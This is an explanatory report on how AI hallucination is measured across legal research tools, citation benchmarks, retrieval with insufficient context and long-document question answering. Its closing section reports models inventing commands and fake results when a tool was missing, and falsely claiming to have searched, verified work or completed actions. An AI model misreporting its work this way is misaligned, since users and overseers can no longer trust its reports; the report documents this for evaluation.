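The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's product. Critics called the comparison unfair, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI is not meant for researching cases and statutes, and named Westlaw AI-Assisted Research as "the right tool for this work". Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

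Thomson Reuters then gave the team access, and the updated study appeared within weeks. The critics were right that the choice of product mattered. The Westlaw product gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded that the study included types of questions the company rarely or never sees from customers. Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy for its product in internal tests on real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer. The study's figure was 42%, and would have been only 67% even if every incomplete response had counted as accurate, so the questions or the grading must have differed a great deal.

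Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose challenging queries and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the advertising suggested, and only the vendors know what customers ask. The oddest questions, those with false premises, can't explain the high hallucination rates, because the four systems were most accurate on them. Rates stayed high on ordinary research questions. Nobody outside Thomson Reuters can check the 90% figure without the questions and answers behind it.

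LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate and that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than it did. It also said it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests. The point about the new version is fair, since the study doesn't cover it. The definition probably matters less than LexisNexis implied. All six examples of Lexis+ AI hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues print contain a false statement about the law or a case, and would count as errors under most definitions.

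### Legal research in 2025

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, tested a later generation of tools in July 2025 for its report *VLAIR* (2025). At least six law firms helped write 200 questions on US law, and Vals AI discarded one as faulty. Three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the questions, as did ChatGPT with web search and a group of lawyers barred from using generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

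The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, so access to a legal database made no visible difference to whether answers were right. It did improve the sources, with the specialist products scoring six points higher on average for citing relevant and valid law. ChatGPT did better only on questions that needed the latest information, which it could find on the open web.

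An accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were hallucinated. Graders gave each answer zero to three points, with two for an answer that reached the right conclusion but had small errors or omissions. A set of 100 answers would score 80% if 80 were perfect and 20 completely wrong, but also if 40 were perfect and 60 earned two points each. Vals AI reports no hallucination rate, so its results can't show directly whether tools have improved on the hallucination rates of 17% to 33% measured in 2024.

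The questions were also easier to research. Each came with an instruction, such as "Search California primary law", that specified the jurisdiction, which removed one of the main causes of error in the Stanford study. Average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

Misleading wording still led some AI products to misread questions. One question asked about the remedies available in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers saw that it concerned the sale of securities and got full marks. Some of the AI products took it to be about real estate and scored from 3% to 80%.

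All four products could search, so the report has no closed-book result to compare with GPT-4's. But when ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it often said so and then answered from memory. Graders gave some of these answers partial credit.

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part in Vals AI's legal research benchmark. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication, which may favor products whose makers expect to do well. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

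### Legal work from supplied documents

Newer tests use tasks from a lawyer's work instead of questions. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, built a benchmark in which each task comes with what Harvey calls a "closed-universe" set of client documents. In one task, the model receives a company's contracts and an internal memo and must report which contracts restrict a change of ownership. This is a grounded test, with far longer sources than Vectara's articles.

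Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* runs 120 private tasks of this kind in 24 areas of law. Three judge models grade the work against a list of criteria. A further check compares the work with the source documents and flags hallucinations as material if they would mislead a reader on a point of substance. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every criterion. Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly affect which work lawyers prefer.

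These are some of the leading results as of early December 2026:

| Model | Full marks, no material hallucination | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law made about three material hallucinations in every 100 tasks, so hallucinations can have kept it from getting full marks on at most about 3% of tasks. On the other tasks where it lost marks, it missed at least one criterion, which is easy to do when a task has many. A model that had a 94.4% chance of meeting each of 27 independent criteria would meet all of them only 21% of the time. Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 but averaged more than one material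 hallucination per task, which a score based only on the criteria would not have shown.

The 0.03 is the number of material errors per task, checked against documents the model already has, while the 17% for Lexis+ AI is the share of responses with any error, so comparing them does not show progress since 2024. A model can score well on this benchmark and still cite an overruled case when it has to find the law itself. Results can also differ between runs of the same benchmark. Vals AI tests models on Harvey's tasks with Harvey's own tools and grading, and warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

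## References written from memory and references found by search

Chatbots produce two kinds of bad reference. A non-existent reference names a paper, case or web page that nobody can find. An unsupportive reference names a real one that doesn't say what the chatbot claims, as in the misgrounded legal answers. Models writing from memory produce both kinds. Search prevents most non-existent references but is much less reliable at preventing unsupportive ones.

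### Medical references from memory

For *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to reproduce the reference lists of 11 systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question that meet stated criteria, so its reference list can serve as an answer key. All 11 covered randomized trials on the rotator cuff, a group of muscles and tendons in the shoulder. All were published in 2020, before ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021.

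The team gave each review's criteria to the July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and asked for randomized trials that met them. They made each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept whichever reply listed more. Then they looked up every reference and counted it as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
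|---|---|---|---|
| References returned | 139 | 119 | 104 |
| Hallucinated | 55 (39.6%) | 34 (28.6%) | 95 (91.3%) |
| Found in the original review | 13 | 16 | 0 |

Even the real references were often unsuitable. Half of GPT-4's 85 real references were not randomized trials, although the user had asked only for those. None of the replies included advice to check that the references existed.

The two-out-of-three rule is lenient. A reference with the right title and first author passes even if it has the wrong year, journal and DOI (the permanent code under which a publisher registers a paper). Only 17 of GPT-4's real references had a correct DOI. If the team had required one, GPT-4's hallucination rate would have been about 86% instead of 28.6%.

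Another early test produced lower figures for GPT-4. According to *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Walters and Wilder checked 636 citations in literature reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Of GPT-4's real citations, 24% contained errors, so about 38% of all its citations were fabricated or contained errors.

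### Newer models with search turned off

Seifi and Seyfi (2026) ran a similar test in March 2026 for *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, with browsing turned off, on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar conditions. They asked each model for exactly ten peer-reviewed papers per topic, all from 2020 or later, and told it not to fabricate any. Two specialists then checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written them.

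The specialists scored each reference from 0 (fully accurate) to 3 (completely fabricated). The columns below apply three increasingly strict rules to the same references.

| Model | Fabricated | Fabricated, or wrong title, author, journal or year | Any error, including typos and wrong page numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 10% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 44% | 69% |
| Grok-4 | 50% | 66% | 73% |
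| All three | 28% | 40% | 55% |

Seifi and Seyfi use the last column as their hallucination rate. The 2024 rule would give a rate between the first two columns, because every fabricated reference breaks it and only references with a wrong title, author or year can break it. GPT-5.3's rate under that rule would therefore be between 27% and 44%, at best about the same as GPT-4's 28.6% from 2023.

That doesn't show that OpenAI's models have stopped improving, because the two requests differed. A model that could recall only six suitable papers had to invent four or ignore the instruction to give ten. Recent papers have also had less time to be mentioned in training text, but the 2024 study accepted older ones.

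Accuracy varied greatly by topic. All ten of Grok-4's references on raised pressure inside the skull were accurate, but all ten on monitoring the injured brain were wrong, and nine of those were fabricated. Ten references per topic are too few to rank the topics, but the pattern suggests that errors cluster within a reply, so one accurate list is weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

Researchers still don't agree on when to call a reference hallucinated. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* (2026) uses nearly the same rule as Chelli and colleagues. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) calls a reference hallucinated only if no matching publication exists. If a model gives a real paper's title with the wrong first author and year, the scabies study counts the reference as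 hallucinated, while the rosacea study counts it as inaccurate.

### Why references are hard to recall

A reference combines several facts, and all of them must belong to the same paper. If a model gets each of six details right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 74% of its references will be completely right.

Some details of a reference are much easier to reconstruct than others. The title of a trial usually names the treatment and the condition, so a model that roughly remembers the trial can come close. A model generally can't work out the digits of a DOI from the paper's subject, so it has to have memorized them. GPT-4's results in the 2024 study fit this explanation. Among its real references, 99% of the titles and 87% of the author lists were correct, but only 20% of the DOIs were.

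Predictable titles also make false references easy to write. Chelli and colleagues show one reply in which four of five invented titles began with "Tranexamic acid for the prevention of bleeding in arthroscopic", and all four supposedly appeared in the journal *Arthroscopy*. Another invented reference resembled two real papers, and the model may have blended their titles and authors.

Models may be more likely to hallucinate about a paper when they know a little about it than when they know nothing. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented papers and real papers with fewer than 50 citations, requesting details such as authors, year or DOI. Models tended to decline questions about the invented papers but to give wrong answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about the real papers because those papers left some traces in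 the training data.

A missing identifier can be a sign that a reference is fabricated. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54% of fabricated references had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with 14% of accurate ones. But DeepSeek-V3 supplied identifiers for all eight of its fabrications. Three of the 85 fabricated references had an identifier that led to a real publication, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have been misled.

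### What changes when a tool can search

A search tool can copy a paper's details from a page instead of reconstructing them. In August and September 2024, 13 health sciences librarians asked six chat tools for articles on two medical topics, repeating each request to get more. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, report how many of the citations matched no existing source:

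| Tool | Share of all citations | Share of distinct citations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 81% |
| Gemini | 63% | 72% |
| Copilot | 42% | 73% |
| Claude | 27% | 40% |
| Perplexity | 3% | 6.5% |
| OpenEvidence | 0% | 0% |

The two tools with the lowest rates are built around search. Perplexity searches the web, and OpenEvidence draws on medical literature. Microsoft's Copilot was formerly called Bing AI, after the company's search engine, yet 42% of its citations matched nothing. The study doesn't show whether Copilot searched for each request, and a product with a search engine may still answer from memory.

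Copilot's rate rises to 73% when each work counts only once. The same real articles kept turning up for different librarians, while invented ones rarely appeared twice. Someone who asks once for a few articles might therefore see a better rate than someone who keeps asking for more and discards the repeats. (These were mostly free versions from 2024, and the librarians didn't all use the same ones.)

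The librarians checked whether each article existed and suited the topic, but not whether it supported any of the tool's claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists (which is all a working link shows), whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision the reader has to make.

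SourceCheckup (2025) tested whether the sources that models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup found valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models with retrieval. Such a model can find a relevant guideline and then add a dose, an exception or a degree of certainty that the guideline doesn't contain.

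A link can also lead to a different source from the one named but still support the claim. Reviewers in *Prompt matters*, a 2024 study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, had a separate category for links like this, where the linked source contained the cited information. A test that checks only for the named source would count such a citation as an error, while one that checks only for the information on the linked page would pass it.

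### Why Grok 3 scored both 94% and 2.1%

Search tools can also fail to identify a page whose text the user already has. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results that March in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that xAI's Grok 3 answered 94% of the queries incorrectly. On Vectara's old leaderboard, Grok 3 hallucinated in only 2.1% of its summaries. The two tests measure different things:

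| | Vectara's old leaderboard | Tow Center |
|---|---|---|
| What Grok 3 received | A short article | An excerpt from a news article |
| What it had to produce | A summary | The headline, publisher, date and web address |
| What the grader checked | Whether the article supported the summary | Whether the article, publisher and address were right |
| What the rate counts | Summaries with unsupported material | Incorrect answers to 200 queries |
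| Rate | 2.1% | 94% |

Grok 3 didn't need to know who had published an article or where it was online to summarize it. In the Tow Center test, a perfect summary of the excerpt would have earned no credit. A model that summarizes supplied text well can therefore do very badly at tracing that text to its source, and the error rate on one task can't be used to predict the rate on the other.

The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. They gave every excerpt to all eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. Over 60% of the answers were incorrect. Perplexity's free version was wrong 37% of the time.

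CJR doesn't say exactly which grades it counts as "incorrect". One grade, "partially incorrect", is for answers that got some attributes right and others wrong. If CJR counts these, the 94% includes answers with the right article and publisher but a broken link. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, and it often invented an address even after identifying the article correctly. But broken links can't explain all the incorrect answers, since 94% of 200 queries is 188, which leaves at least 34 with some other fault.

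One wrong character can make a web address useless, as it can a DOI. Grok 3 may have written many addresses from memory or by imitating a publisher's usual pattern, instead of copying them from search results. The researchers can't confirm this because they saw only the finished answers.

DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source in 115 of 200 queries. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok declined less often than the free ones, so they gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. The same trade-off appears in closed-book tests.

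Some publishers had blocked the tools from their sites, so a tool could fail even if it was good at searching. The researchers expected it to decline in such cases. They also ran each query only once and acknowledge that people may not normally use chatbots this way. The 94% is how often Grok 3, as it was in early 2025, failed to identify and link to articles correctly, not the share of its statements about the news that were false.

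### HalluHard and the effect of search

*HalluHard* allows a closer look at what search changes because Fan and colleagues ran two models on the same starting questions with search off and on. The benchmark has 950 such questions in four fields:

- *Legal cases (250):* mostly questions from Magesh and colleagues' study, with 50 new ones based on California bar exams.
- *Research questions (250):* questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have over 1,000 citations and half have 5 to 30.
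- *Medical guidelines (250):* open questions, like those in a written exam, based on published guidelines.
- *Coding (200):* programming requests in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

Each question starts a conversation in which the tested model gives three answers. After each of the first two, another model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. The tested model sees its earlier answers when it responds. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

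For the three fields other than coding, the judge extracts statements that have a citation, searches the web for each cited source, and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It counts a statement as a hallucination if the reference isn't genuine or the source doesn't support the statement. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the benchmark's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

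To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 starting questions in each of these fields and sampled five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field. Coding answers seldom cite anything, so the judge looks for installation commands, imports and function calls that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as hallucinated.

| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking, search off | GPT-5.2 thinking, search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on |
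|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search cut the rate substantially on research and medical questions. The small increases for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on coding could be due to chance, so search had no clear effect there. On legal cases, reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. With search off, its rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 33.5% at medium effort, the setting used in the table.

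The averages combine shares of claims with shares of whole coding answers, so they have no single denominator. Opus 4.5 with search and Westlaw's product in 2024 both have a hallucination rate of 33% on legal questions, but the match is a coincidence because *HalluHard* counts claims, while the earlier legal study counted whole responses.

Even the closed-book rates are far above those in OpenAI's tests of long answers. In *HalluHard*, gpt-5-thinking hallucinated 87.3% of its claims about research questions, compared with 1.1% of its claims about broad concepts in OpenAI's test. The questions in *HalluHard* require more specialized knowledge, and its judge also counts true claims with bad citations as hallucinations.

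### Which failures search removes

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself failed. Subtracting that share from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims whose reference was genuine but did not support them.

| Model | Search | Reference failed | Reference genuine, claim unsupported | Total hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | Off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
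| GPT-5.2 thinking | On | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the failed references for both models. For GPT-5.2, that accounts for nearly the whole improvement, since the share of claims with a genuine but unsupportive reference barely moved. For Opus 4.5, that share fell by half. (Fan and colleagues' own figures for unsupported content are higher, at 73.8% and 51.6% for GPT-5.2, because the judge also marks content as unsupported when the reference fails.)

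GPT-5.2 did get somewhat better at citing sources that support its claims. Without search, 72% of its claims had a genuine reference, and about two thirds of those were unsupported. With search, 94% had a genuine reference, and about half of those were unsupported. The lower failure rate was offset by the larger number of claims with genuine references. Among Opus 4.5's claims with genuine references, the unsupported share fell from 74% without search to 24% with it.

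Fan and colleagues suggest that the sources explain part of the difference between the two models. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and many of these are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from search results. A model that can't open a paper may see only its title and abstract and fill in the method or results from memory. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia-style sources, which are easier to read. Opus 4.5's lower hallucination rate may therefore reflect easier sources as well as more careful reading. A researcher who needs citations to original papers might not see the full benefit.

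The judge is strict, which raises all of these rates. It failed one reference for giving a page range of 637–644 instead of 637–645, so the "reference failed" column includes real papers cited with small errors. A claim also fails if the source supports only part of it. In one case, a model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on teaching physics. The book supported the general advice but not the sample questions the model had added, so the judge marked the claim as unsupported.

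Two postgraduates checked the judge on about 120 claims from ten answers. It agreed with them on 97% of the references but only 88% of the decisions about support. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93% of those decisions, and most of their disagreements were over whether a source had to use the claim's own terms. The judge's errors are too few to explain Opus 4.5's fall from 84.0% to 29.6%, but they make the exact unsupported share uncertain.

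Hallucination rates also rose as conversations went on in the three fields that required citations. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In tests without search, 34 of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers (with reasoning off) reappeared in later ones, compared with 10 of 256 for Opus 4.5. In coding, the rate fell, probably because follow-up questions moved from building a whole program to fixing a single function, which gave models fewer chances to invent code.

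## Documents that lack the answer and tools that are missing

Search usually lowers a model's hallucination rate, but retrieving text that lacks the answer can raise it. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66.1% when its documents didn't contain the answer. Both figures come from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a post by Rashtchian and Juan (2025) about *Sufficient Context*, their earlier paper with Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024).

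### When a text is sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. If the question is which laboratory housed Room 404, the supposed origin of the "Page Not Found" error code, a text that places the room at CERN is sufficient. An explanation of what a 404 error means and what causes it is on topic but insufficient.

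A reader may combine facts from the text but may not guess at links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the reader can conclude that Ali lives in France.

The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so a system can apply it while answering a real user, when nobody has an answer key. For the same reason, a text with a wrong answer counts as sufficient, so the misprinted Everest article would be sufficient for a question about the year of the climb.

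The researchers labelled 115 pairs of question and context by hand. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with 93% of their labels, and the team then used it to label three larger sets of questions:

| Dataset | Questions | Where the context came from | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (facts that change over time) | 452 | Web pages that people had chosen to support the answers | 77% |
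| Musique (two to four facts to combine) | 500 | 20 snippets supplied with each question | 45% |
| HotPotQA (one or more facts from Wikipedia) | 500 | Five passages found by a search | about 44% |

More than half of the Musique questions lacked sufficient context, even though the dataset includes the snippets. Some errors in such tests that look like misreading are therefore failures to abstain.

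### Why abstention falls

Gemma's two rates seem to cover different sets of questions. In the paper's charts, the closed-book results include every question, and only the results with retrieval are split by whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question. The 66.1% would then cover only the questions with insufficient documents, and those questions may be harder.

That can't explain the whole rise. Such questions make up 23% of FreshQA. Even if all of Gemma's closed-book errors had been on those questions, its closed-book error rate on them would have been only about 45%. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 18% for the other two datasets.

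Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident, so it answers when it should decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval but only 18.6% with it. Abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Claude's 52% looks too high, because the paper also reports that Claude answered more than half of the questions in each dataset correctly with retrieval. Some of the abstentions became correct answers, which is the purpose of retrieval. The team didn't directly test whether confidence explains the drop. It could also occur because a passage on the right subject supplies wrong candidates, such as a list of actresses when the question asks about one of them.

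In the error model, the effect is a rise in g, the share of unknown questions that a model answers anyway. If Gemma knows a tenth of the answers from memory (k = 0.1), g has to rise from about 0.11 to 0.73 to produce the two rates:

0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 10% with no context, and 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 66% with insufficient context

With these values and a misreading rate of 1.5%, if a search found the answers to 80% of the questions, Gemma would get 14% of all the questions wrong, more than with no search. Retrieval would lower the error rate only if the search found at least about 87% of the answers.

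Retrieving insufficient context does less harm to a model that already guesses instead of abstaining. With retrieval, the share of questions that Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered wrongly fell from 63.6% to 59.4% on Musique and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotPotQA. Retrieval helped even though many contexts in both datasets are insufficient, because Mistral seldom abstained without it.

The results on the 115 hand-labelled questions are also milder:

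| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Every model declined at least half of the questions with insufficient context, and Gemma's error rate was about 33%, half the 66.1% figure. This group has only 52 questions, so a rate near 35% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. There is good evidence that insufficient text does harm with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude, but GPT-4o shows almost no effect here. The amount of harm appears to depend on the model and the questions, and all these models date from 2024.

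### Selective answering

A model that declined whenever the context was insufficient would also withhold correct answers. In the three datasets, the larger models answered roughly 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, or could combine a fact from the text with one learned in training. A guess on a yes-or-no question also has a 50% chance of being right.

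Joren and colleagues therefore combine two signals. A smaller judge model, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. The answering model also rates its own confidence. GPT and Gemini give their two most likely answers with a probability for each, while Gemma produces 20 answers and then repeatedly judges whether they are right. Logistic regression turns the two signals into an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the system withholds the answer if that estimate is too high.

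The system's operator chooses the cut-off. A strict one leaves more questions unanswered but makes the remaining answers more reliable, which might suit a medical service. In many of the tests, using the sufficiency label with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised accuracy by 2% to 10% among the questions the system answered. The largest gains were for Gemma on HotPotQA. On Musique, the label didn't help Gemma, and the formula gave the label no weight.

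Training a model to abstain worked badly. The team retrained Mistral on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. On Musique, the retrained model declined to answer 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. When the team retrained the model on the original answers alone, it never abstained, so the "I don't know" examples restored only a few abstentions.

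A system can also search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a product that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. In its example, a user asks for the specifications of the server used in a project, but the project's documents give only the server's ID. A single search stops there, while the newer system can look up the ID in a second database. This raises s, the share of questions for which the search succeeds, instead of lowering g.

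### Questions about what a document leaves out

In those datasets, missing answers are a by-product of how the context was put together. Testers can also ask about missing information on purpose. For example, they can write misleading questions about articles too recent to be in the training data and have a person confirm that the articles don't answer them.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, automated the idea and ran it on 172 billion tokens of text. A program fills a database with invented facts, then uses templates to turn them into documents and questions. Because the facts are invented, no model can have learned them in training. The program also has a record of exactly what each document contains, so it can mark the answers without a judge model.

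Some questions are traps that ask about a person or thing that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document omits. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of these trap questions that a model gets wrong, usually by inventing an answer instead of saying the information is missing.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on collections of 32,000 tokens. 26 of them also received 128,000 tokens, and 11 received 200,000, or about 150,000 words. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate under any of the settings tried:

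| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

At the shortest length, the typical model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and dropped for seven. Some of those seven were weak models that were getting worse overall. Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy dropped from 54% to 44%, so its lower fabrication rate is hardly an improvement. GLM 4.7, a much stronger model, also improved at 128,000 tokens but failed badly at 200,000.

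Roig stresses that none of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%. However, of the five models that had been below 10% at 128,000 tokens, only Qwen3 Next was tested at 200,000, and it missed the mark by a quarter of a percentage point. GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, wasn't tested at 200,000. The results therefore don't establish that every model fails at that length, though GLM 4.6 shows how suddenly a model can fail.

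Vectara's rates also generally rose with article length, but longer articles led to longer summaries with more claims to get wrong. Here the program marks one answer per question at every length, so the increase must have another cause. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) point to the irrelevant information in longer contexts, which disturbs the model as it writes. They split the retrieved text into smaller pieces to limit the damage. Fetching more passages makes the answer more likely to be among them but also adds text that doesn't help, so anyone who builds a retrieval system has to balance the two effects.

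A model's ability to find facts doesn't reliably predict how it handles missing ones. At a context length of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions whose answer was in a single document, but it made up answers to 53% of the questions whose answer was missing. A fabrication rate should also be reported with the success rate on answerable questions, because a model can get a low fabrication rate by declining to answer almost everything, as it can on AA-Omniscience.

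The fabrication rate covers only test cases where the needed information or tool is missing. If one question in 20 asks about something the documents leave out, a model with a 25% fabrication rate would give about 1.3 fabricated answers per 100 questions, in addition to its ordinary reading errors.

Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, has published the raw outputs, so others can check the marking. The study includes no closed models such as GPT or Claude, and newer models may do better with long texts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) reports that five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini Flash model, recalled 98% to 100% of the facts they were asked about from a text of up to 64,000 tokens. Clear differences between text formats appeared only from 128,000 tokens. But those figures cover only facts that were in the text, and a model with good recall can still fabricate often, as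 Llama 3.1 70B did.

### Missing files and tools

Sometimes the model has no access to the source at all. A user might ask for a summary of an attached contract but forget to attach it, or ask how many customers are in a database that the model can't reach. The model should say that the contract is missing or that it can't reach the database. It invents its own input if it instead summarizes an imaginary contract or reports 4,312 customers.

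Anthropic calls this input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two tests of 500 prompts each:

- *Missing tools:* the task needs something the model doesn't have, such as a way to run code, read files or query a database.
- *Missing context:* the prompt refers to an absent attachment or contains a placeholder that nobody filled in.

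Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of the prompts with a missing tool (76 failures) and 93.8% of those with missing context (31 failures). Earlier Claude models did far worse on missing tools. Opus 4.5 avoided hallucinating on 35.1% of those prompts and Opus 4.6 on 26.0%. They often wrote a fake command followed by a fake result, as though a program had run. Mythos Preview more typically wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

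OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test, in which models were given tasks that would normally require a search, but without access to the search tool. OpenAI counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was missing. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly revised version of the test later that month, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol. For the Luna models, the old version failed only about three times as often as the new one.

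OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behavior, so ChatGPT users may see fewer failures. A related test uses coding tasks to check whether a model falsely reports that it completed an action, verified its work or had access to a tool. OpenAI chose tasks likely to elicit such reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading reports four times as often as Astra.

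The broken-search test checks whether a model misleads the user about having searched, not whether its answer is true. A model fails if it recalls the right answer from memory but lets the user believe it has searched, and passes if it admits the search didn't work and then guesses wrongly. A factuality test would reverse both verdicts.

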